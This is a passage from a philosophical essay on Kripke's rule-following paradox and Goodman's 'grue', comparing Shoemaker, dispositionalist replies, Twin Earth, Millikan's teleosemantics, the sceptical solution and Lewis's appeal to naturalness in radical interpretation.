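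She could also say that meaning plus is a basic state of mind, which nobody can explain in other terms. Ginsborg thinks this reply makes the sceptic, as most people read him, too easy to answer. Kripke admitted that it may be irrefutable but thought it desperate. Miller explains the difficulty using a comparison with courage drawn by Crispin Wright, a British philosopher. A recruit who runs away at the first sign of the enemy was probably never brave, whatever he believed about himself. Likewise, if the woman confidently answered "5" to every large sum, we would normally conclude that she hadn't meant plus. But we take people's word for what they mean, as we don't for a recruit's courage, and they don't work out what they mean by watching themselves. Anyone who believes in a basic state of meaning has to explain how the woman can know so easily that she is in it when her later behaviour can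 show that she was wrong.

This demand doesn't refute the basic state, and Miller doesn't say that it does. The sceptic's argument works by elimination, so it depends on his list of candidates being complete. Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, points to a large gap in that list. Kripke criticises theories that tie each word to its own dispositions, but he pays little attention to theories that interpret a speaker as a whole, such as Davidson's, even though interest in radical interpretation was then near its height.

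### From "plus" to "green"

The argument does not depend on any special feature of numbers. Suppose the gemmologist has called hundreds of emeralds "green". In 2041 a miner hands her a new one, and she looks at it and says that it is green too.

The sceptic suggests that until t she meant grue by "green" and bleen by "blue". Every stone she had called "green" was both green and grue, so her notebook fits this suggestion. The new emerald is green, and nobody examined it before t, so it is bleen. If she wants to keep her old meanings, she should therefore call it "blue".

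She may reply that she learned "green" from a sample and decided to apply it to everything of the same colour. Kripke anticipates this reply and answers that by "same colour" she may have meant the same schmolor. Kowalenko credits the word "schmolor" to a 1961 paper by Joseph Ullian, and Shoemaker also used it. Picturing the sample doesn't help either, because the colour she pictured was then both green and grue.

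Kripke's example of grass and the sky uses the version of "grue" that applies to momentary stages of things. On that version, a green lawn stops being grue at t and the blue sky starts being grue, so a speaker who had meant grue by "green" should begin to call the sky "green". Hacking (1993), in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'*, says that a 1960 article by Barker and Achinstein first made this version widely known. On Goodman's version, the speaker should relabel different objects, but the sceptic's argument works with either version.

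Hacking begins from Kripke's contrast between his own question and Goodman's. Goodman asks why we shouldn't predict that grass, which has been grue in the past, will go on being grue. Kripke asks how we know that we didn't mean grue by "green", so that we should now call the sky "green" and not the grass. Goodman is asking about things nobody has yet examined, and he takes the meanings of the words for granted. Once a gemmologist has looked at a new emerald, she knows which prediction about it was right. The sceptic's question would still be open, because he accepts what she sees and asks what to call it.

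The colour version is close to some of Wittgenstein's own examples. Hacking cites notes from 1943–44 in which Wittgenstein asked how he knows that the colour he is now seeing is called "green". Those notes were published only after Kripke first gave his lectures.

Philosophers disagree about how closely Goodman's problem about induction is connected to Kripke's paradox about meaning. *Goodman Paradox, Hume's Problem, Goodman-Kripke Paradox* argues that the paradox about meaning can have no consequences for induction. Kripke suspected that nobody could seriously consider Goodman's problem, as Goodman formulated it, without also considering Wittgenstein's, but he never developed the comparison, as Sahu complains in *Is New Riddle of Induction a Form of Rule-Following Skepticism?* Both sides seem partly right. What "green" meant in 1990 has no effect on whether chemistry gives good reason to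 expect an unmined emerald to be green. But Goodman's appeal to entrenchment needs a fact about which class of things "green" has been picking out, so it fails if the sceptic is right that there is no such fact.

Kowalenko goes further and treats both puzzles as cases of a single one, the rearrangement of what words refer to. He strengthens the parallel by altering quus so that it subtracts once the numbers reach 57, and by introducing a partner, quinus, that subtracts small numbers and adds large ones. Someone who grew up with these two functions would need two clauses to define "plus", just as a speaker of "grue" and "bleen" needs two to define "green". The definitions are exactly parallel, but rearranging the stranger's three stones did not change which of her sentences were true, while reading "+" as quus preserves truth only for sums she has already done. If "+" alone changes its meaning,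 "68 + 57 = 125" becomes false, so Kowalenko says that the reinterpretation has to extend to the speaker's whole language. Mr. B had to move from a partial switch to a complete one for the same reason.

### What the sceptic supposes and what he concludes

According to MacCartney, Kripke would argue that what people project can change even though they keep using the same words, whereas Shoemaker argues that the idea of a change in what people project is incoherent, even if the words changed.

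The reading suits the sceptic's opening better than his conclusion. He begins by supposing that the woman meant quus in the past and means plus now. He has to grant her present meaning so that he can put the question to her in words they both understand. If his supposition were true, her meaning would have changed while her words stayed the same. But he uses the supposition only to ask what makes it false, and when she can't say, he concludes that there was never a fact about which function she meant. He then gives up the assumption about her present meaning too, since the same argument applies to her present use of "plus". If there are no facts about what she meant at either time, her meaning can't have changed.

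MacCartney supports the sceptic's opening with a story about delirium. Suppose we did mean gold by "gold" and gase by "gase". In a temporary delirium, we might come to believe that we had always meant gold by "gase". If we then found that the huge number g is gold, we would call it "gase" and think we were keeping to our old usage. The sceptic's suggestion is the same mistake with the two words exchanged, so MacCartney concludes that it is at least possible.

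This shows that people can be wrong about what they used to mean. But the story assumes that they meant something, so it can't support the sceptic's conclusion. The delirium also changes how people use their words. Their usage is the same only up to that point, and they would have called g "gold" if they had stayed well.

### Whether the arguments conflict

| | Shoemaker | Kripke's sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
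| Whose meaning is in doubt | Mr. B's, for Mr. A | The speaker's own |
| What may count as an answer | Anything Mr. B could do, before or after t | Any fact at all, including facts about her mind |
| What the argument takes for granted | What Mr. A means by his words | At first, what she means now; later, no meaning at all |
| Conclusion | Nothing would be good evidence that Mr. B projects "grue" | No fact makes it true that she means plus or that she means quus |

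Shoemaker could agree with much of what the sceptic says at the start. The sceptic offers no evidence that the speaker meant quus, and Kripke thinks the hypothesis is crazy. So Shoemaker's claim that there couldn't be good evidence for such a hypothesis is no objection to the sceptic's opening. The claim is also compatible with the sceptic's conclusion. If there is no fact about whether Mr. B projects "grue" or "green", it is hard to see how there could be good evidence that he projects "grue".

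But the sceptic's conclusion also undermines the rest of Shoemaker's argument, which assumes two things the sceptic denies. Mr. A is supposed to find that the best explanation of Mr. B's behaviour is that "grue" is Mr. B's word for green. This explanation requires a fact about what Mr. B means. Mr. A must also mean green by his own word "green", or we learn nothing from his translation.

Shoemaker's last step, that we can't intelligibly contemplate adopting a policy of projecting "grue", creates a conflict in the other direction. If the gemmologist meant grue by "green", she was projecting "grue" whenever she inferred from past emeralds that the next would be "green". The sceptic's opening hypothesis therefore attributes to her the policy that Shoemaker finds unintelligible. If Shoemaker were right, the sceptic couldn't raise his doubt about colours. He could still raise it about sums, because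 the woman calculates her answers rather than inferring them from earlier ones, and anyone who has read the definition of quus can calculate with it.

The two arguments also have a similar weakness. Shoemaker moves from a lack of evidence to a lack of intelligibility, which seemed to require the verification principle. Ginsborg similarly asks why, on the usual reading of Kripke, the woman's inability to justify her belief that she meant addition should show that the belief isn't about a fact. Miller replies that we don't need the verification principle in general. We need only the narrower claim that facts about meaning could not lie beyond all possible evidence, which he finds as plausible as the same claim about what is funny. It seems that a joke couldn't be funny if nobody could ever find it funny, however well they understood it.

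This defence is more useful to Kripke's sceptic than to Shoemaker. The sceptic lets the woman use every fact, including facts about what goes on in her mind. Shoemaker considers only what Mr. A could learn about Mr. B from outside. Mr. A could therefore miss a fact about meaning even if someone who knew all the other facts could not.

### Three kinds of constant behaviour

Whether meaning can change while behaviour stays the same depends on which behaviour we have in mind.

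"Usage" might mean the record of what a speaker has said and done so far. Two people with matching records can mean different things. For example, two car park attendants might both charge £2 an hour, but one thinks the charge stops rising at £12 and the other thinks it has no limit. Their records may be identical until a car stays for more than six hours. Shoemaker has no reason to deny that matching records can go with different meanings, since he gives Mr. B every opportunity to reveal himself after t. The sceptic needs only a matching record to begin his argument, but it doesn't establish indeterminacy, because we naturally suppose that the attendants already differ in what they would charge for a longer stay.

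We might instead take "usage" to mean everything the speaker would do in any circumstances, whether or not they arise. To reach his conclusion, the sceptic must then show that even the complete list of what the woman would answer leaves open whether she means plus or quus, for example because some of those answers might be mistakes. This is much harder than his first step, and many of his critics resist him here.

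Shoemaker's argument depends on this wider kind of behaviour, because he claims that nothing Mr. B could do would be good evidence of an unusual policy. The laboratory test casts doubt on that claim, because after a complete switch Mr. A and Mr. B would apply their words alike but send different crystals for testing. The sceptic could accept the test and still ask what makes it true that Mr. B means emeruby by "emeruby".

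Finally, "use" might mean a whole community's use of a word. Other people have added numbers larger than 57, so the woman could point out that they all answer "125". The sceptic can then choose a larger number, since people have only ever computed finitely many sums. *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation* quotes a passage in which Kripke denies that any objective fact that we all mean addition explains why we agree in particular cases. Wright (1984) likewise holds that a community can secure objective meaning no better than a solitary speaker can, although it may give us a thinner notion of correct and incorrect usage.

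The sceptic therefore has to rule out all three kinds of behaviour as the source of meaning, along with everything in the speaker's mind. Shoemaker doesn't need to consider a whole community, because his argument requires only one Mr. B and one Mr. A. But the worry he took from Goodman was about a community that came to project "grue". If everyone there had always used "green" for grue things, nobody could be Mr. A.

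## Whether dispositions, surroundings or community fix meaning

The gemmologist has an obvious answer to the suggestion that she meant grue by "green" until 2040. If somebody in 1990 had handed her a newly mined green emerald and convinced her that the year was 2041, she would have called it "green", whereas someone who meant grue would have withheld the word. She had this disposition in 1990, even though nobody tested it.

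Her answer relies on dispositionalism, the theory that what someone means by a word consists in how she is disposed to use it. On the simplest version, the gemmologist means green by "green" if she is disposed to apply the word to green things and to nothing else, both before and after t. Likewise, someone means plus by "+" if she would answer every problem of the form "x + y" with the sum.

Dispositions can rule out deviant interpretations that fit the record of what a speaker has said. In *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) imagines a foreman who tells a bricklayer to add bricks to a stack two at a time. If the bricklayer takes this to mean two at a time up to a thousand and four at a time after that, he may protest straight away, because he can't carry four bricks. Blackburn calls a person who secretly follows such a rule, but is otherwise just like everyone else, "a theoretician's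 fiction".

Kripke objects that a speaker's dispositions are finite, that she is disposed to make mistakes, and that meaning concerns what she ought to say rather than what she will say.

### Sums too long to finish

Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to answer with their sum. If the sceptic redefines quus to differ from plus only for numbers of this size, the person's dispositions fit both functions.

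Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that will never arise. A brittle glass would break if it hit a rock on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, the answer a woman would accept to a huge addition problem is the one she would reach by repeating procedures she is disposed to use, even though she isn't disposed to repeat them so many times.

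Column addition illustrates this reply. In each column she adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so she needs to know only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. Those 200 responses, together with the habit of moving one column to the left, determine an answer for every pair of whole numbers. The sceptic might suggest that she would treat 3 + 5 differently if it came up in the millionth column. Blackburn answers that one could equally call the glass "shmittle", meaning that it breaks when struck except on certain unobserved occasions. Taking this seriously means doubting dispositions in general, whereas Kripke meant to show that dispositions fail to fix meaning even if we accept them.

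Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, also defends appeals to ideal conditions. Nobody knows everything that would happen if molecules behaved as the ideal gas laws assume, but we still know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with the pressure on it. He admits that some idealisations prove nothing. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that doesn't mean it can. In 1989 he thought it was up to Kripke to show that idealising a person who adds is like idealising the tortoise.

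By 2015 Boghossian had come to think that a person's dispositions are limited in a way that a glass's are not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, a glass could break on Alpha Centauri without any change in its physical make-up, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to handle numbers that are too large for her now. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that she therefore has the potential to be world champion.

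This objection is less convincing against column addition, because each step takes only an ordinary brain, and other people could carry on where she left off. A worse difficulty is that people make mistakes. Suppose she gets one column in ten thousand wrong. She will complete a thousand columns without a mistake about nine times in ten, but a million columns less than once in 10^43 attempts. So the answer she would reach by repeating her steps through a million columns would almost certainly be wrong. A dispositionalist can use the steps to pick out addition only if he can discount the mistakes.

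### Systematic mistakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman called Smith who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means, her answer is correct, because she means a function that adds without carrying. Boghossian gives a similar example of a speaker who calls horses "horse" but would also call certain cows "horse" on a dark night. On the simplest version of dispositionalism, the speaker's word means horse or cow.

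The same thing happens with colours. The gemmologist would call a white stone "green" if she didn't know it was under a green lamp, so her word seems to mean something like "green, or white and under a green lamp". This deviant interpretation doesn't mention a date or any unusual stones. The sceptic about "plus" doesn't need a sum that nobody has tried, either. If the woman answered "125" to 68 + 57 last week, he can still ask whether she was adding correctly or making a mistake in quus. So dispositionalists have to say which of a speaker's dispositions count.

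Blackburn suggests looking at how people correct themselves. An answer counts if the speaker would keep it after investigating. This deals with random slips, because someone who repeats a calculation will rarely slip in the same way twice. Smith will get 28 again if she repeats her method, but she may count two heaps of 19 marbles, find 38 and withdraw her answer. Then her wider dispositions favour addition. If she would stick to 28 whatever anyone showed her, it is doubtful that she means addition. The gemmologist can likewise carry the stone to a window and withdraw the word "green".

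Warren selects dispositions differently in "Killing Kripkenstein's Monster" (2020). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a woman means addition if she is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with her general cognitive functioning, as drunkenness, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air would. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as she does more sums. An accountant who keeps making one mistake in every ten thousand sums would fail this condition, though she might pass if we counted only the answers she keeps after checking.

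The encyclopedia entry objects that a woman could have the disposition Warren describes and mean some function like quus, so that her answers would be wrong. It questions whether a description of normal situations could exclude every such function without mentioning what she means. But on Warren's theory this isn't a real possibility, because anyone who reliably gives the sum when her head is clear means addition. To refute him, a critic needs an independent example of a clear-headed speaker who reliably goes wrong. Such examples are easier to find for colour words than for sums, because the gemmologist can be sober and well rested and still misjudge colours under the green lamp. One could also require good light, but false beliefs could still mislead her.

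Boghossian argues that no list of conditions will exclude every false belief that could lead someone to misapply a word. In his example, Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and takes it for a magpie. Neil may think that magpies look like that, that they are the only birds nearby, or that the Pope, whom he always believes, has called this bird a magpie. Given suitable background beliefs, almost any sight can lead to almost any belief. The conditions under which Neil would apply "magpie" only to magpies must therefore exclude an endless variety of background beliefs. To exclude them, the dispositionalist has to say which of Neil's brain states are beliefs with those contents, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

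This is a strong argument against finding the right conditions for each word separately. It is weaker against a theory that interprets all of Neil's dispositions together, as Davidson's interpreter would, and Jackman complains in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that Kripke neglected such theories. An interpreter can conclude that Neil means the ordinary thing by "magpie" and has extraordinary faith in the Pope, because together these make the best sense of what he would do. But the dispositions don't themselves determine what counts as making the best sense.

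In *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, Lane objects that dispositionalists speak of a disposition to use the same sign again but never explain what makes it the same sign. Suppose we count "green" uttered before t and "blue" uttered afterwards as a single word. The gemmologist is disposed to apply this word to green things before t and to blue things afterwards. This regrouping doesn't make anything she says false, because each utterance still applies to what it ordinarily applies to. But it shows that a dispositionalist has to assume that some similarities among sounds matter and others don't.

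### Machines that break down

Kripke argues that pointing to a machine that adds, or claiming to be one, does not answer the sceptic. A program written on paper consists of symbols, which the sceptic can reinterpret. A physical machine can handle only finitely many numbers, and it can break down. In a passage Gandon quotes, Wittgenstein says that we often talk as if a machine's parts could move in only one way, and asks whether we are forgetting that they might bend, break off or melt.

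If a wire melts in a pocket calculator and it displays "5" for 68 + 57, its owner calls this a malfunction because the designer meant the calculator to add. But a designer who wanted it to display "5" could have chosen a wire that would melt at the right moment. Kripke concludes that the physical facts about a machine don't settle whether it has malfunctioned. Blackburn imagines two identical calculators that compute the same deviant function instead of addition, one because of a hardware fault and the other because its designer intended it to. They have the same dispositions, but only the faulty one is making mistakes.

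The designer's intentions distinguish the two calculators, but they don't answer the sceptic's original question, because he will ask what fixes the content of those intentions. Blackburn thinks dispositionalists can still appeal to more than the disposition to give answers. The woman would check a surprising result and perhaps withdraw it, while a simple calculator would do neither.

Kripke thought that the possibility of breakdown also refutes functionalism, the theory that a mental state is a state of an abstract program that the brain carries out. Any physical object that carries out a program does so imperfectly, so we can say which program it is carrying out only if we already know which events are breakdowns.

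### What a speaker ought to say

Kripke's remaining objection would apply even if somebody found a disposition that matched addition exactly. He writes that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive". If the woman means plus and wants to keep to that meaning, she ought to answer "125", but it doesn't follow that she will.

Boghossian thinks "normativity" is just a new name for the familiar fact that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. He therefore requires dispositionalists to identify the correct dispositions without mentioning meaning, and to show that having them amounts to having a standard that speakers would want to meet. He allows that the second task might be possible. Perhaps the correct dispositions are those a person has when her cognitive mechanisms are working properly, and one can say what "properly" means without circularity.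 Blackburn is closer to Kripke here. He thinks dispositions can select which function we mean but don't explain what it is to be faithful to a rule we followed before.

The British philosopher Paul Horwich rejects much of this demand in "Meaning, Use and Truth" (1995). On his view, a word's meaning consists in the basic regularity that explains people's overall use of it. For "green" this might be a readiness to accept "that is green" when looking at something clearly green. If the word means green, it is trivially true of green things, and Horwich doesn't think we must also be able to derive this from the regularity. He holds that we ought to apply the word to green things because of the general value of believing what is true.

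Horwich's reply seems right about obligation. A spy who calls a green signal "blue" to mislead the enemy says something false, but he may be doing what he ought to do. The word's meaning makes his statement false, while other considerations determine whether he should make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many critics of the claim that meaning is normative, including Boghossian in his later work. But Horwich's reply doesn't answer the sceptic's question about grue. The sceptic wants to know why this regularity constitutes meaning green, and saying that the word is true of green things if it does mean green doesn't explain that.

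### Twin Earth

So far the candidates for what fixes meaning have all been facts about the speaker. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that two people could be alike in all these respects and still use a word for different things. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a complicated chemical he calls XYZ, which looks and tastes like water.

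In 1750 nobody on Earth or Twin Earth could tell the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth at that time had an exact double on Twin Earth, except for the water in their bodies.

| | Speaker on Earth | Double on Twin Earth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid in the rivers | H₂O | XYZ |
| Says on seeing a glass of H₂O | "Water" | "Water" |
| Says on seeing a glass of XYZ | "Water" | "Water" |
| What "water" is true of, according to Putnam | H₂O only | XYZ only |

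Putnam's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People on each planet learn "water" from local samples.
2. They use it for whatever is the same liquid as those samples.
3. Whether something is the same liquid depends on its composition, even if nobody knows what that is.
4. The samples have different compositions on the two planets.
5. So the word is true of different things on the two planets.

In support of this, suppose a traveller brings some XYZ to Earth and chemists discover that it isn't H₂O. People would probably say that they had been wrong to call it water. But when jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, people went on calling both of them "jade". Whether a word's meaning depends on hidden composition therefore seems to depend partly on how its users are disposed to respond to discoveries. Putnam's two speakers share these dispositions too, and differ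 only in their surroundings.

Putnam's Twin Earth is another case in which meaning varies while behaviour stays the same. Kripke's sceptic concludes that nothing makes it true that the woman means plus and not quus, but on Twin Earth there is a fact about which liquid each speaker's word is true of, and anyone who knew what was in the rivers could discover it. An interpreter who studied only the speakers' words and movements would miss the difference, but Davidson's interpreter also considers what they are talking about.

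But surroundings don't help much with "plus", since arithmetic is the same on both planets. They don't distinguish green from grue either, because every sample from which the gemmologist learned "green" was both. The sceptic can also question step 2, because the surroundings determine what the samples are but not which similarity to them matters. By "the same liquid" speakers might have meant a grue-like relation, which holds between the local samples and anything that is either H₂O and examined before t, or XYZ and not examined before t.

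The American philosopher Fred Dretske's proposal, which Boghossian mentions, has a similar limitation. Dretske held that a word's meaning depends on the conditions under which the speaker learned it. If her teachers showed her horses in daylight, this may rule out the interpretation that her word "horse" also applies to cows on dark nights. But if she learned "green" before t, it doesn't rule out the interpretation that she means grue.

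### Millikan's hoverflies

Ruth Millikan, also an American philosopher, appeals to the much longer history of evolution. In "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke–Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990), she describes how a male hoverfly chases a passing female. He turns to intercept her, and the angle of his turn depends in a regular way on how fast her image moves across his eye. A deviant rule could fit every turn hoverflies have ever made but give a different angle for some speed that has never come up.

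Millikan replies that the simple rule, not the deviant one, explains why male hoverflies caught females and reproduced, and so why there are hoverflies today. The deviant rule's exception never applied, so it contributed nothing to their success. Conforming to the simple rule is therefore the biological purpose of the mechanism that turns the fly. A fly can fail to achieve this purpose, for instance if he has a damaged eye, so biological purpose provides a standard that doesn't depend on what the individual fly is disposed to do.

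People didn't evolve to do sums, but Millikan thinks that new purposes can derive from older ones. The mechanism that changes a chameleon's skin has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on something no chameleon has ever sat on, the resulting pattern still has a purpose. In the same way, general learning mechanisms could give the woman the purpose of adding when she sees "+", even for numbers nobody has ever added.

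Millikan's account handles mistakes better than simple dispositionalism does, and it offers one way to explain the "properly" in Boghossian's suggestion about cognitive mechanisms. It is less clear that it excludes grue. Our ancestors' colour vision helped them find green plants, and all the plants they found were also grue. Millikan can reply that colour vision was useful because the plants were green, not because they were grue. That is plausible, but it assumes that some properties are better suited than others to explain things.

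Boghossian declines to say whether Millikan's theory relies on ideal conditions for using a word. If it does, Neil's case is a problem for it too, because his mechanisms may be working as they should when his trust in the Pope leads him to call a currawong a magpie.

A further difficulty comes from Davidson's 1987 story in which lightning strikes a swamp and by pure chance produces an exact physical double of him. The double is disposed to use "green" just as Davidson was, but it has no evolutionary history and never learned a word. On Millikan's theory it means nothing by "green", and Davidson concluded much the same because it had no past contact with things. Others find this hard to accept, since an interpreter could talk to the double for years without noticing anything wrong.

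### The sceptical solution

On the sceptical solution that Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, no fact about Jones makes it true that he means addition by "+". The solution instead describes when people are entitled to say that he does, and why saying so is useful. They may say it if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if his mistakes aren't bizarre, as "5" for 68 + 57 would be. Similarly, parents say that a child has learned "green" once she uses the word much as they do. Saying so is useful because people depend on one another's usage, as a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does.

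According to Kripke, nothing in this practice would entitle us to say that a person considered on his own had made a mistake. He doesn't conclude that a castaway can't follow rules, but he thinks that if we say the castaway does, we are applying our community's tests to him. Blackburn finds this obscure. He discusses Michael Dummett's example of a man who has always lived alone on an island, finds a Rubik's cube and learns to solve it whenever he likes. The man seems to be following principles whatever any community thinks of him, just as there can be a tree on his island whatever anyone thinks.

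Boghossian doubts that the tests mention a community. If Jones's teacher knew that her own arithmetic had become bad, it would be absurd for her to require Jones to agree with her. She would want to know whether Jones usually gives the sum, and her own answers would matter only as a guide to that. A test of whether Jones gives the sum concerns only Jones. Kripke can't object that "sum" might mean something deviant, because he uses ordinary words to describe the practice himself. Boghossian adds that a description of how we talk about meaning couldn't show that every possible language needs a community.

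He also argues that the sceptical solution is inconsistent. To say that a meaningful sentence doesn't state a fact, one has to treat truth as a real property that only some meaningful sentences are candidates for. But whether a sentence is true depends on what it means. If there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about which sentences are true, so truth can't be a real property.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler objection. "Let's write a fugue!" doesn't state a fact, but it can still be used correctly or incorrectly. One possible rule is that Glenn uses it correctly when he plans to write a fugue. Another is that he uses it correctly when he plans to write a fugue before some date or a novel after it. Something has to make the first rule the one that applies to him. "Jones means addition" also needs a rule for its use, even if its purpose isn't to state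 a fact, so the sceptic's question comes up again. This objection seems more damaging than the charge of inconsistency because it doesn't depend on a theory of truth.

### A community that only seems to agree

Crispin Wright once defended the view that using a word correctly consists in agreeing with one's community. On this view, unlike the sceptical solution, facts about a group's dispositions fix meaning. Boghossian objects that if one person would mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, so would 17,000 people like her. The theory implies that they would all be right to call it "horse". Blackburn similarly argues that if everyone else suddenly started saying that 57 + 68 is 5, a person who went on saying 125 would still be correct.

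A community's record is also finite. Blackburn imagines a "thoroughly Goodmanned community" whose members have all interpreted the same training differently. One might mean green by "green", another grue with t in 2040, and another grue with t in 2050. They have agreed about every stone so far and believe they share a language. The sceptic can ask what makes it true that we aren't like them, just as he asked the woman what makes it true that she is following yesterday's rule.

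Blackburn's remarks about the bricklayer suggest an answer. If someone convinced these people that it was already 2045 and showed them a green emerald straight from the ground, they would disagree about what to call it. The same experiment would expose the community in Goodman's worry, where everyone means grue with the same t, although only an outsider would find their answers odd. In both cases, they differ from us in how each person is disposed to use the word. Having neighbours makes it more likely that someone will notice a slip, but it adds no new kind of fact to those available to a person on her own.

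*A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* accepts the sceptic's conclusion that nothing makes the use of a word correct or incorrect, but denies that this makes communication impossible. It explains meaning by agreement in people's dispositions, or by the stability of a single speaker's dispositions if she is alone. This works well enough for the customer and the grocer, who can do business as long as they count alike. It works less well for two farmers who agree one dark night that the animal in the next field is a horse. In the morning they see a cow and say that they were both wrong, and it is hard to believe that they were merely using the word differently the night before.

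## Whether naturalness or rationality rules out deviant meanings

An interpreter who wants to make the best sense of everything a speaker is disposed to do has to know what counts as best. The American philosopher David Lewis tried to spell this out in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He supposes that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his particles are doing, his physical history, and what he would do in circumstances that never arise. We have to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean.

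Lewis asks how the physical facts about Karl make it true that he believes, wants and means what he does, not how anyone could find this out in practice. He imagines an all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the question. He assumes that two Karls who were exactly alike physically could not differ in what they believe, want or mean. Putnam's speakers on Earth and Twin Earth are not a counterexample, because one has been drinking H₂O and the other XYZ, which is a physical difference.

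A correct interpretation of Karl has to satisfy six principles, at least roughly. Lewis takes them from common sense:

- **Charity:** Karl believes what he ought to believe and wants what he ought to want, given the life he has led.
- **Rationalization:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons to move as he does.
- **Truthfulness:** he tries to utter sentences only when they are true in his language, and expects the same of others.
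- **Generativity:** the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- **Manifestation:** what he is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes.
- **The Triangle Principle:** his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Charity here allows Karl to disagree with us, but it requires that a single method of learning from experience would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. If his teachers deceived him, he should have the false beliefs we would have had in his place. Lewis answers the complaint that this relies on our own opinion of what Karl ought to believe by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

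Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis prefers to use all of the speaker's behaviour to work out their beliefs and desires first, and only then what their sentences mean. He admits that some indeterminacy may remain. Quine's examples convinced him that the meanings of whole sentences don't fix the meanings of the words in them, and a compulsive thief may have desires so confused that no interpretation fits them well. But he refuses to accept that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. He writes that if you prove they can, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

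### Exchanging one possible world for another

Nine years later, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis himself gave a proof of this kind. He showed that fit, the requirement that an agent's beliefs and desires make her actions reasonable given her evidence, does not by itself rule out preposterous interpretations.

Suppose the stranger has to choose a setting for Um, the emerald still in the rock. A jeweller will fit the stone after her death, so she will never learn its colour. She orders a green setting. On a reasonable interpretation, she is 90% sure that Um is green and wants the setting to match, while on a perverse one, she is 90% sure that Um is blue and wants them to clash. Each cell below gives the probability she assigns to the stone's colour, then the value she places on the result.

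| Setting and stone | Reasonable interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green setting, Um green | 0.9, worth 10 | 0.1, worth 0 |
| Green setting, Um blue | 0.1, worth 0 | 0.9, worth 10 |
| Blue setting, Um green | 0.9, worth 0 | 0.1, worth 10 |
| Blue setting, Um blue | 0.1, worth 10 | 0.9, worth 0 |

On both interpretations, a green setting has an expected value of 9 and a blue one an expected value of 1, so the two interpretations explain her order equally well.

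The general proof works the same way. Lewis calls two possible worlds equivalent if the subject has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. If an interpreter swaps the probabilities and values of two equivalent worlds, every action open to the subject keeps the same expected value. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, applies this to Goodman's riddle by swapping worlds where all emeralds are green with the nearest worlds where all emeralds are grue. This works only if "grue" differs from "green" for stones the subject will never come across, but there are many such stones.

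### Green as the more natural property

Lewis excludes the perverse interpretations by appealing to charity, which he explains partly in terms of naturalness, the degree to which a property marks a real similarity among things. Having unit charge is perfectly natural. Most of the properties we talk about are less natural than that, to widely varying degrees. On the account in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. More natural properties are more eligible, meaning fitter to be what somebody thinks or talks about.

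Lewis also needed this distinction for his theory of laws of nature, which he identified with the regularities in the true system that best combines simplicity with strength. Anyone can make a system look simple by inventing a word. If "F" is true of all and only the things in worlds where the system holds, the whole system follows from the axiom "everything is F". Lewis therefore compares systems only when their basic words stand for perfectly natural properties. Goodman's speakers could likewise define "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen", but if green things really are more alike than grue things, their choice of basic words doesn't make the two properties equally natural.

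Lewis concludes that a reasonable person is biased towards believing that things are green rather than grue, and by the principle of charity we attribute this bias to the stranger. The perverse interpretation of her order fits what she did, but it attributes to her an expectation that her evidence doesn't support and a desire that nothing in her life explains.

He treats Kripke's puzzle about "plus" similarly. Adding isn't perfectly natural, but quadding, his word for applying the quus function, "is worse by a disjunction". He doesn't rely on a disposition to add, since the woman, given a very large sum, might neither add nor quadd but complain that her homework was too hard. She still means addition, because addition is the default and nothing about her favours quaddition.

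In response to a similar suggestion, Kripke had argued that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is already a fact for them to be about. Lewis thinks that being assigned a certain content by the best interpretation is part of what it is for a state to have that content, and that naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation best. He therefore avoids Kripke's objection, because he doesn't treat naturalness as evidence of a hidden fact. On this view, it isn't a discovery of psychology that people mostly think about fairly natural properties.

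Naturalness may also exclude the successor reading of "vell", since being the successor of a green thing takes longer to define than being green.

### How Lewis differs from Shoemaker

Both Lewis and Shoemaker would say that Mr. A should take an ordinary neighbour's "green" to mean green. Shoemaker reaches this conclusion by asking what could be evidence about the neighbour, and Lewis by asking what makes an interpretation of him correct. So if the neighbour does nothing to favour the grue-like reading, Lewis's theory implies that the reading is false, without relying on the verification principle. Shoemaker's argument shows only that nobody could have good evidence for that reading.

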